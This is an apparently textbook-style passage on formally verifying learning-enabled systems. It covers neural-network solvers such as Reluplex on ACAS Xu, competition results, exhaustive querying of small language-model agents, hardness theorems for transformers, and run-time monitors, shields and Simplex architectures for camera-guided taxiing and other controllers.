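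The poster also shows that the name of a learning method does not reliably indicate what engineers can check. Like the copilot, the poster's agent uses reinforcement learning, but it turns the paths it finds into new Soar rules.

### How much to leave to learning

Learning stays checkable when it can change only a few things, within limits engineers know in advance, so that a model checker can prove the required properties for every possible result. An alert threshold, for example, can take infinitely many values, but if a fixed rule keeps it between the normal limit and the safety limit, an SMT-based checker can treat it as one unknown number in that interval. The rule must be one that learning can't change, because a threshold that stayed within the limits during training may still leave them later.

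The more decisions a model leaves free, the fewer properties engineers can prove. The copilot's model leaves free only the decision whether to raise an alert, so engineers can still prove properties that depend on its rules for changing sensors. If a neural network made all the copilot's decisions and the model left every one of them free, engineers could prove only the properties that hold whatever the network decides. To prove more, they would need to know something about the network or put fixed rules between its decisions and the aircraft.

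## Checking a learned agent directly: network solvers and exhaustive querying

When a neural network makes the decisions, engineers have no rules to translate for a model checker. They can instead use a solver to reason about the network's arithmetic, which can cover infinitely many inputs but only works for fairly small networks. They can also run the network on every input that could occur in the task and record its outputs. This works for a network of any size, as long as the task is small.

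### Why a language model has no tractable state space

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. A program could in principle try every one and record the output, since the number is finite, but a computer that had tried a billion billion inputs a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ of them.

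Model checking can work even with infinitely many possible inputs if they can be sorted into a manageable number of groups that the agent treats alike. The air-taxi copilot's throttle is a real number, but the takeoff rule tests only whether it is below 0.9, so a checker can treat all the values below 0.9 as one case. A language model's weights contain no readable test of this kind, and two prompts that differ by one word may get the same answer or opposite answers. "No tractable state space" means that there are too many inputs to try one at a time and no known way to group them like this.

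The prospects are much better for a network with few inputs and simple arithmetic. The standard example is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft.

### A decision table turned into neural networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft which way to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

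Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction and heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the system's last advice determine which of the 45 networks is used. That network scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn of 1.5 degrees a second, and a strong left or right turn of 3 degrees a second. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

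Developers had tested the collision-avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But the inputs are real numbers, so untested values always remain between the tested ones, and a network could output a bad advisory there.

Each network contains 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it is not:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

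A unit is active if it passes the sum on and inactive if it outputs zero. Once a solver has fixed which units are active, the network only multiplies by constants and adds. Linear programming, a standard and fast method, can then check whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output. But a network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units, so a solver has to avoid examining most of them.

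### Two units worked by hand

A tiny network shows how this is possible. Its input x is a position error between −1 and 1, positive to the east and negative to the west. Two units and a sum turn it into the size of the error, y:

a = max(0, x)
b = max(0, −x)
y = a + b

(The equations come from an example by Katz and colleagues, who describe the output as identical to the input. This is true only when x isn't negative.) Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.

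Bound propagation carries the range of possible values forward through the network. Since x is between −1 and 1, a and b are each between 0 and 1, so y is between 0 and 2. This range is correct but too wide to prove the property, because bound propagation ignores the connection between the two units. For y to reach 2, both units would have to output 1, which would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time.

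The solver can restore it by splitting on the first unit:

| Case | x | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| First unit active | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| First unit inactive | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

Both cases satisfy the property, so the proof is complete. Two units have four patterns, but the solver did not have to split on the second unit, because in the first case the new range of x already forces that unit to output zero. Branch-and-bound applies the same idea to large networks. The solver bounds the output, splits the problem if the bound is too loose, and splits again only in unresolved cases.

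Better bounds can make a split unnecessary. The solver can use a straight line as an upper bound on each unit's output, instead of a range of numbers. For x between −1 and 1, a is never more than (x + 1)/2, and b is never more than (1 − x)/2. The two lines add up to 1 for every x, which proves the property. In larger networks the gaps between the lines and the true outputs build up from layer to layer, so solvers combine linear bounds with splitting.

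Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, starts with a value for every variable and repairs the values that don't fit together. To find out whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output y of at least 0.5, it starts with every value at zero. Since y is too low, it raises y to 0.5, then raises a, the first unit's output, to 0.5 to match. The first unit can't output 0.5 while x is zero, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5 too. All the values now fit, so x = 0.5 is an answer. Reluplex splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

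### Hard in theory, slow in 2017

No solver can be fast on every network unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property made up of linear conditions on inputs and outputs is NP-complete. One run of the network is enough to check a proposed counterexample, but finding one can be as hard as finding values that satisfy a logical formula, and every known method for that takes exponential time in the worst case.

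The proof turns a formula into a network. Each yes-or-no variable becomes an input, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A condition such as "p or q or r" becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − (p + q + r))

which is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all the conditions. Its output can equal the number of conditions only if some choice of values satisfies all of them, so a fast solver for every network would also be a fast solver for every such formula. (A few extra units deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

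ACAS Xu was nevertheless within reach, though slowly. On eight simple properties with a limit of four hours each, two general-purpose SMT solvers solved none and two others solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, and the slowest took 93 seconds. Katz and colleagues then tried ten more demanding properties, including these:

| Situation and required advice | Networks | Result | Total time for solved cases |
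|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | holds for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder distant and much slower: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | holds for 1, fails for 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | holds for all | 11 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | holds | 5 hours |
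| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | fails | 11 hours |

For the first property, Reluplex needed about 1.5 million splits across all the networks, a tiny fraction of the 2³⁰⁰ that a single network could require. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough for the bounds to determine the rest.

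The last failure in the table exposed a real fault. The network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures of the second property occurred because the networks strongly favour repeating their last advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers decided that this was acceptable. People sometimes resolve a counterexample by changing the requirement, as happened with the flight control system that Backes and colleagues analysed.

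### What solvers could handle in 2026

Solver developers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of that year's 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of two hours and 40 minutes per network to check the first property in the table above. The improvement comes partly from graphics processors, which all three tools used, and partly from better bounds and better ways of choosing where to split.

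The other results show where the limits are. "Solved" means that a tool either proved the property or found a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Image classifiers, 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Image classifier, 200 classes | 3.6 million | 178 of 200 |
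| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 (one tool reports 200) |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGG16 is by far the largest network, but in some of its problems only a single pixel may change. For the traffic-sign classifiers, the tools solved 36 problems, all by finding counterexamples, and none proved a property. The vision transformers are the networks in the table most similar to a language model, but they are far smaller, and the organisers of that test had already cut them to two or three layers. A transformer multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, and it uses curved functions, so fixing a finite number of on-off patterns doesn't reduce it to linear arithmetic.

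The tool ACT reports solving all 200 transformer problems, but ten of its answers on other problems were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. We can't tell from the transformer problems whether its proofs are right, because the organisers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. The next best result, 123 problems solved, is safer to rely on.

Solvers can themselves have bugs. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition with one error. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors; its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Another tool, NeuralSAT, solved 2,637 problems but made 94 errors. For an aircraft, wrongly reporting that a single property holds is enough to undermine the safety argument. Ladner and colleagues therefore want solvers eventually to produce proofs that a separate program can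 check.

Many solvers also treat all quantities as exact real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step, so a proof may not hold when the program runs on an input very close to the boundary between two decisions. As with the Soar translator, the proof is about a model of the agent, though this model differs from the running program only by rounding.

Developers can train a network so that its properties are easier to prove, but this training lowers its accuracy. One set of image classifiers in the competition was trained this way. The two networks trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range in every pixel classified 84% and 85% of ordinary test images correctly. The two trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255 classified only 57% and 58% correctly. For about 35% of the test images, a solver could prove that those two networks give the right answer under any change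 within the 8/255 limit. Even after this training, the best tool solved only 38 of 60 problems that the organisers had chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty.

### Solvers and language models

The sentence classifiers in the table show one way to apply a solver to language. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network then sorts the sentences into two classes. In one of the two datasets, the network has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The researchers generated variations of a sentence and took the smallest box containing their numbers. The task was to prove that every point in the box gets the right label. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662.

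These proofs cover only the small classifier. A new variation of the sentence may fall outside the box, because nothing limits the numbers the language model assigns to it, and a counterexample inside the box may not correspond to any sentence. No one has a formula for all the ways a pilot might say that the GPS is wrong. Proofs about ACAS Xu avoid this difficulty because "the intruder is within a certain distance" is already a range of numbers.

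Solvers can also examine single layers of language models such as GPT-2, as Ladner and Althoff (2026) show in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers often interpret a layer using a simpler stand-in network, and the solver bounds how far the stand-in can deviate from the real layer when synonyms replace words in a sentence. Ladner and Althoff write that such verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They had to construct the range of inputs for each layer separately, from the values that altered sentences produced there, instead of carrying one range from the first layer to the last. The bounds for each layer therefore don't combine into a theorem about the model's final answer.

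Even a perfect solver can't prove some properties, because the network doesn't have them. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next token 21% of the time, so no solver could prove that the choice of synonym never affects its prediction.

### From one answer to a whole flight

A solver proves an input-output property, which specifies the network's output for a given range of inputs. But avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of outputs. The system runs in a closed loop because each piece of advice turns the aircraft, which changes the next inputs, and ACAS Xu also uses its last advice to select the next network.

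Suppose the intruder is directly ahead and the networks alternate between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. They never advise "clear of conflict", so they satisfy the property Reluplex proved, but the aircraft weaves towards the intruder. The real networks tend to repeat their last advice, which makes this behaviour unlikely, but the property doesn't rule it out. Katz and colleagues left for future work a proof that following the advice avoids collisions.

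One way to check the network together with the aircraft it controls is to follow a range of positions through time. The solver bounds the network's outputs for that range, calculates where the aircraft could be one step later, and repeats this with the new range. Ladner and colleagues list CORA as a tool that does this for tasks such as keeping a car at a safe distance. Because each step's bounds are slightly too wide, the range tends to grow, and after enough steps it may include a collision that no real run would reach.

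Engineers can also prove safety by induction. They look for a set of collision-free states that the system never leaves under the controller. A system that starts in the set is safe forever, so there is no need to follow it step by step. The competition included 12 problems of this type, with two to six numbers describing the system. The best tools solved all 12, proving six safe and finding counterexamples for the other six. Each network in these problems includes a model of how the system moves, so the proofs depend on that model's accuracy.

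An input-output proof can be enough when the team proof, built from the contracts, already covers what happens over several steps. Suppose a small ReLU network replaced the copilot's rule for alerts, with the differences between the sensors as its inputs. A solver could then prove that the network alerts whenever the error is in the safety range, which would discharge that part of the copilot's contract. A solver could also prove a guarantee that refers to the past, such as keeping the same sensor until the pilot agrees to a change, if the network receives the current sensor and the pilot's answer as inputs.

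### Asking a language model in every reachable state

Solvers aren't needed if there are few enough situations. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) check a language model without looking at its weights. Their agent has three parts: a program that describes the current state in a prompt, the language model, and a program that reads an action from the model's answer. A separate model of the environment gives the probability of each possible result of an action.

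The tool starts in the initial state, writes the prompt, gets an action and adds the states that could follow. It repeats this for each new state until no new ones appear. The model checker Storm then uses the resulting network of states, linked by probabilities, to calculate the exact probability of a failure. The approach resembles AJPF, which ran a BDI agent's own program in every state it could reach.

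Gross and colleagues tried it on three tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a frozen lake on a four-by-four grid with four holes. The agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. In the second, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the third, a trader buys and sells shares and must not go bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets.

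| Agent | Falls into the water | Runs out of fuel | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0.98 (17) | 0 (6) | no result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.97 (17) | 1 (11) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n | 0.96 (17) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.96 (17) | 0 (11) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (4) | 1 (11) | 0 (48) |
| Agent trained by reinforcement learning | 0.18 (14) | 0 (252) | 0 (130) |

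Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading. Reaching the goal takes at least six moves, and so at least seven states, but Mistral's model has only four. The only way to avoid the holes within four states is to choose "up" every time and slide back and forth along the top edge, so Mistral stays safe without ever reaching the goal. Checking a safety property alone doesn't reveal this, so engineers would also have to calculate the probability of reaching the goal.

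DeepSeek's zero for the taxi calls for similar caution. Two of its answers contained no valid action, and the program that reads the answers can substitute a default in such cases. The theorem applies to the whole agent, including the prompt and the default, so changing either could alter the result.

All five language models are small enough to run on one ordinary computer, so their scores are little guide to how stronger models would perform. The method and its conditions would be the same for a stronger model.

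### Small tasks, repeatable answers and no memory

The first condition is that the environment is small, because each reachable state needs its own query. Querying Llama on the 691 states of the trading task took 678 seconds, about one second per state. A million states would take 12 days at that speed. DeepSeek, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake. At that rate, a million states would take 28 years.

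Quantities such as altitude are a further obstacle, because the model's answer at 1,000 feet doesn't show what it would do at 1,001 feet. Engineers could limit the number of possible prompts by rounding the altitude before it goes into the prompt, but the aircraft would then have to use the same rounding in flight. Giving the pilot two buttons for "agree" and "disagree" would add little to the number of states, but letting the pilot speak freely would bring back the 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

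An alert decision could have few enough possible prompts for engineers to query them all. A prompt that names one of three sensors, one of four error ranges, one of four phases of flight, and the pilot's last response (agree, disagree or none) has only 144 versions. Querying the language model with each version would give a complete table of its decisions, which a model checker could treat like hand-written rules. But the aircraft could then carry the table instead of the language model, so exhaustive querying is most useful when engineers want to check a model's decisions once and then freeze them.

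The second condition is that the same prompt always gets the same answer. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so an answer during the check may differ from the answer in flight. Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to prevent this, so their result holds only for a language model running with that seed. A checker could include the token probabilities in its formal model if it had access to them, but the program the researchers used to run the language models didn't provide them. Allowing for every possible answer would be safe but would usually leave almost every action open.

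The third condition is that the agent has no memory, so its action depends only on the current state. A language model that can read the earlier conversation may act differently in the same state depending on how it got there, so the checker has to treat each history as a separate state. On the frozen lake, each move has up to three results. After 20 moves there can be 3²⁰ (about 3.5 billion) histories, though the lake has only 17 states.

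An agent with limited memory is easier to check. If it could keep only ten yes-or-no notes between moves, there would be at most 17 × 2¹⁰ = 17,408 combinations of state and notes. At Llama's speed on the lake, checking them all would take less than four hours. This count is correct only if the agent has no other access to the past, not even one line of old conversation in the prompt.

### What the theorems about transformers rule out

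Several theorems show that verifying transformers, the networks behind language models, is impossible or extremely hard in general. Each theorem depends on an idealised transformer. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) study encoders, which read a whole input and return one result. Their basic problem is to decide whether any input makes a given encoder answer "yes". This is a verification problem if "yes" stands for an unsafe answer.

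| Assumptions about the encoder | Result |
|---|---|
| Inputs of any length, unlimited precision | undecidable |
| Inputs of any length, with precision that grows as the logarithm of the input length | undecidable |
| Inputs up to a given maximum length | decidable, but NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete depending on how the problem states the maximum |
| Inputs of any length, a fixed number of bits for every value | decidable, but NEXPTIME-hard |

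"Undecidable" means that no program can give the right answer for every encoder of that type. The proof assumes an encoder with quite powerful parts: exact information about each token's position, a small ReLU network that helps decide which tokens matter, and "hardmax" attention, which considers only the tokens with the highest score. Real language models use softmax, which gives every token some weight. NEXPTIME-hard problems are decidable, but in the worst case any algorithm needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

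The logarithmic assumption is still an idealisation, because it lets precision grow with the input. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), which analyses transformers of this kind, points out that real ones use a fixed precision, so the last row of the table is the closest to a real model. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) considers another idealisation, in which each attention step selects exactly one token. Deciding whether two such transformers accept the same inputs is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that even the memory required can grow exponentially. The same paper mentions a 2026 proof that verification is also undecidable for softmax transformers if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

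These theorems describe how the difficulty of verification grows across a whole family of transformers. They don't show that a particular language model can't be verified, and a particular model may be much easier to verify than the worst one in the family. A copilot in service would have fixed weights, a fixed number of bits and a maximum input length, so it would have finitely many inputs. A program could eventually get the answer by trying them all, but this would take far too long to be practical.

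The undecidability results also concern methods that always give an answer. Sälzer and colleagues note that undecidability doesn't rule out incomplete methods, which may stop without a result. A solver that proves a property for some models and reports "unknown" for others can still be sound. ReLU networks are a precedent for practical progress despite a hardness result. The NP-completeness proof and the first ACAS Xu results appeared in the same paper, and nine years later solvers could settle all 186 problems in under two minutes each.

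## Deriving what the learned part must do, and monitoring it

Neither solvers nor exhaustive querying can verify a large network that steers by camera, because nobody can list all the images it might receive or write a formula for them. Engineers can still keep the compositional proof by leaving the network out of the model and calculating what it must do to keep the system safe. A small program can then check this condition while the system runs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an aircraft that taxis by camera.

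### An aircraft that taxis by camera

TaxiNet is an experimental neural network with 24 layers. It takes a picture of the taxiway and estimates how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way the aircraft is pointing. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of the line's direction.

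The researchers applied the basic assume-guarantee rule by treating the controller and the aircraft's motion as M₁, and the camera and network as M₂. A model checker can search M₁, and it found no violations when the estimates were always right. Any violation in this model must therefore begin with a wrong estimate.

The simplest version of the model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, with the centre extending 2.7 metres either side of the line. It also has three directions, and anything within about 12 degrees of the centre line counts as straight. The network can therefore give nine estimates, but the controller has only three commands:

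| Estimated position | Pointing left | Pointing straight | Pointing right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | steer right | steer right | go straight |
| Centre | steer right | go straight | steer left |
| Right | go straight | steer left | steer left |

The next table shows how the aircraft responds to each command. It starts in state A and can reach six others.

| State | True position and direction | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right |
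|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | centre, straight | B | A | E |
| B | left, pointing left | turns too far | off taxiway | C |
| C | left, straight | off taxiway | C | D |
| D | centre, pointing right | A | E | turns too far |
| E | right, pointing right | F | off taxiway | turns too far |
| F | right, straight | G | F | off taxiway |
| G | centre, pointing left | turns too far | B | A |

### Computing the weakest assumption

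The weakest assumption is the least restrictive condition on a component that still makes the whole system safe. Here the component is the camera and network together, and the condition is a state machine that accepts some sequences of estimates and rejects the rest. The algorithm has six steps:

1. **Compose the known parts with the error automaton.** The error automaton is a state machine that follows each run and enters an error state when the run violates the requirement.
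2. **Hide internal actions.** The network never sees the controller's commands, so the condition can't mention them. Only the true positions and the estimates stay visible.
3. **Propagate errors backward.** Suppose the aircraft is in state B and an estimate makes the controller go straight. The aircraft will leave the taxiway before the network can give another estimate, so the algorithm treats that estimate as the error. It moves errors back past commands and changes of position, which the network can't prevent, until it reaches an estimate, which it can.
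4. **Determinise.** If the same visible sequence can lead to several states, the algorithm merges them into one. The merged state counts as an error if any of its members does.
5. **Complete.** Some visible actions can never happen at a given point in the known parts. The algorithm sends these to an extra state that allows anything, because they can't cause a violation.
6. **Remove the error state**, together with every transition into it. The machine that remains accepts only safe sequences.

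For the taxiing aircraft, the sequences to exclude are easy to find by hand. L, S and R stand for estimates that make the controller steer left, go straight and steer right, respectively. No single estimate causes a violation from the start, but four of the nine possible pairs do: LL, LS, RR and RS. After an R, for example, the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, so only a left turn can prevent a violation.

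With three estimates, any sequence that begins with one of those pairs is already excluded. Six more are also excluded, bringing the total to 18 of the 27 possible sequences: SLL, SLS, SRR, SRS, LRL and RLR. In LRL, for example, the aircraft drifts left, straightens up, and then leaves the taxiway on a second left turn.

An estimate can be wrong without being unsafe. In state E, the network can safely estimate that the aircraft is in the centre and pointing right, or on the right and pointing straight, because the controller steers left in both cases. Păsăreanu and colleagues extract rules like this one for each true position, and report that their industrial partner uses them to help decide what to require of the network. Engineers can test the rules on single labelled images instead of sequences.

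### A theorem with a premise nobody can check

The theorem shows that, for every possible camera and network, the whole system satisfies the requirement if and only if the camera and network satisfy the weakest assumption. The assumption is therefore strong enough to guarantee the requirement. It also requires nothing unnecessary, since a network that breaks it will take the modelled aircraft into a violation in some run.

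This gives engineers the first premise of the assume-guarantee rule automatically. The second premise is that the camera and network satisfy the assumption, and Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of this "infeasible". The network is too complex, and although a faster solver would help with that, nobody has a mathematical model of the camera and everything that might affect a picture of a taxiway, such as the light or skid marks.

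Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu had earlier tried to prove part of this premise in *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018). They looked for small regions of inputs in which a network always gives the same answer. Using Reluplex, the solver described in the last section, they found 125 such regions for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu. A run-time guard would catch inputs outside the proved regions. This approach suits a network with five inputs better than one that reads images, because a small region around an image covers only slight changes to it.

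For TaxiNet, the premise is probably false, because the network makes mistakes often enough that it will sooner or later produce an excluded sequence. The researchers measured its error rates on 11,108 images and list them in their appendix. When the aircraft is on the left, the network places it in the centre 68% of the time. When the aircraft is pointing straight, the network reports that it is pointing left 30% of the time.

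### Turning the assumption into a monitor

A run-time monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports or prevents violations of a stated property. The weakest assumption is a state machine, so it can serve as the monitor. After each estimate, the monitor follows the matching transition, and if there is none, it stops the system before the controller acts on the estimate. Because the monitor lets through only sequences of estimates that satisfy the assumption, the second premise no longer has to hold in advance.

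The monitor can't check the weakest assumption in the theorem, because that assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which is unknown and is the reason the aircraft uses a network. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption that refers only to estimates. A monitor that checks this assumption has to reject any sequence that would be unsafe from at least one position the aircraft might be in, so it is never more permissive than a monitor with access to the true position, and it is often stricter.

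If the aircraft might start in state C, on the left, instead of A, the monitor must reject L as the first estimate, although L would be harmless from A. If the aircraft might also start in F, on the right, the monitor must reject R too. It can then accept only S, however long the run, so it is safe but never lets the aircraft steer. If the aircraft might be in either B or E, no estimate is safe.

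In the published model, the restriction does not make the monitor any stricter. The aircraft always starts in A and each command has exactly one result, so the estimates determine the commands and the commands determine the true position. But an aircraft this predictable wouldn't need a camera, because its position could be calculated from its commands. If the model included wind, uneven braking or an uncertain starting point, the monitor would have to be stricter.

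The monitor itself stays small when the model divides the taxiway more finely:

| Ranges of position | States in the known parts | States in the assumption | Time to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 7 | 0.08 s |
| 15 | 2,151 | 43 | 0.14 s |
| 51 | 23,859 | 151 | 2.9 s |
| 101 | 92,709 | 301 | 82 s |

The researchers then added the monitor to a probabilistic model of the system and used the model checker PRISM to confirm that the aircraft never violated the two requirements. This checks that the monitor was constructed correctly, but it uses the same model of the aircraft's motion, so it isn't evidence about a real aircraft.

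They also calculated the probability that the monitor would have to step in. It approached 1 as the run got longer for both a more accurate and a less accurate version of the network, but rose much more slowly for the more accurate one. The probabilities in the appendix, combined with the table of movements, give an 8% chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft by the second estimate, 27% by the fifth and 49% by the tenth.

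These figures are high partly because the model is so coarse that one wrong command can move the aircraft a third of the way across the taxiway. They also depend on the assumption that mistakes are independent, but a skid mark might cause the network to make several in a row.

TaxiNet's accuracy also depends on lighting. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) found in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that it estimated the heading correctly for 91% of images in bright light but only 54% in the dark. The monitor's guarantee is the same in both conditions because it doesn't depend on the network's accuracy, but the aircraft would stop more often in the dark.

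### What a monitor needs

A monitor can guarantee safety only if it can observe the relevant conditions, its warning comes in time, and the system then has a safe action to take.

A monitor can observe enough to enforce some properties but not others. Suppose a neural network replaced the air-taxi copilot's rules. A monitor could still ensure that the sensor in use never changes without the pilot's agreement, because it observes the current sensor, the requested sensor and the pilot's answer. But no monitor could ensure that the reading from the sensor in use is within 50 metres of the true position if the aircraft's only evidence of its position comes from the same three sensors.

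Giving the monitor another source of information can help. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration of the same taxiing task in which separate monitors estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, inertial measurements and conventional image processing. To provoke errors, the engineers trained the network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe.

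Some conditions, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object, are hard to express as measurements. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) proposes defining them with the numbers a learned model uses to represent what it sees. A monitor can then check more conditions, but it also depends on a learned component, which engineers have to justify as well.

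Timing is harder to get right than it appears in the taxiing model. In that model, the monitor rejects a bad estimate before the controller acts on it, and the resulting stop ends the run, but a real aircraft keeps rolling while it brakes. Suppose it is 7 metres right of the centre line, pointing 20 degrees to the right and moving at 5 metres a second, and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 4.3 metres sideways, so it leaves the taxiway even though the monitor worked correctly. At 2 metres a second, it would move only 0.7 metres sideways and stay on the taxiway.

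Cofer's design deals with this by predicting where the aircraft would come to rest. Its monitors can slow the aircraft as well as halt it. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, faced the same problem with a faster system. A neural network kept a pendulum balanced upright on a rotating arm, with a simple conventional controller as backup. The researchers estimated a region of angles and speeds from which the backup could recover, and described it with a single number that is below 1 inside the region. The monitor calculated this number every 2 milliseconds. It switched to the backup when the number reached 1, and returned control to the network only after the number fell below 0.1, to avoid switching back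 and forth repeatedly.

Switching at the edge of the region can be too late, because one bad command might carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the next check. A sound monitor has to predict the next state and switch before the pendulum leaves the region. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge this but omitted the prediction because computing time was short, their estimate of the region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Those are sensible engineering reasons, but without the prediction the guarantee depends on tests.

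### Shields and the Simplex architecture

A shield is a monitor that corrects an agent's actions instead of stopping the system. When the agent has a short list of possible actions, the shield can remove the unsafe ones. For continuous actions, such as a steering angle, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes shields that replace an unsafe action with a safe one.

On the taxiway, a shield given the aircraft's true position would never have to stop the aircraft, because every row in the table of movements has at least one safe command. In state B, for example, the shield would block "steer left" and "go straight" and allow "steer right". If the shield were given only the information that the aircraft was in B or E, no command would be safe in both states, because B requires "steer right" and E requires "steer left".

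*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) presents an algorithm that builds shields automatically from a temporal-logic requirement and a simplified model of the environment. The shield doesn't depend on how the agent learns or decides. The main drawback is that someone has to supply a model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

Shields can also protect an agent during training. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent learned to cross a grid with patches of lava. Without a shield, it earned a reasonable reward but still slipped into the lava at the end of training. The shields for this task allowed a chosen level of risk, and a few violations remained.

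The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha pioneered, combines an unverified high-performance controller, a verified simple controller, and a monitor that switches to the simple controller when the system approaches danger. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the simple controller doesn't need to match the functions of the one it replaces. In a car, for example, it may only need to brake.

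The safety argument is an induction like the one for closed loops in the last section. The system starts in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. At each step, the monitor accepts the network's action only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards, and otherwise uses the backup. The network can be any size because the argument doesn't depend on what it does.

Safety of this kind reduces performance. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a driving simulator in *Synergistic Simplex*. They made a learned driving system miss a parked obstacle by replaying controls recorded on an empty road. A separate safety layer checked for obstacles with a laser scanner and a conventional algorithm, and braked if the driving system had missed one. The obstacle was in the car's lane in one experiment and just beside the lane in the other, with ten runs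 of each.

| Setup | Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle beside lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 | 10 | 10.5 s |
| With safety layer | 0 | 1 | 15.3 s |
| With safety layer that knows the lanes | 0 | 7 | 15.1 s |

The basic safety layer prevented every collision, but it couldn't determine which lane an obstacle was in, so it usually braked to a halt even when the car would have passed the obstacle safely. The improved version used the lane boundaries from the learned system and only eased off the throttle for obstacles in the next lane.

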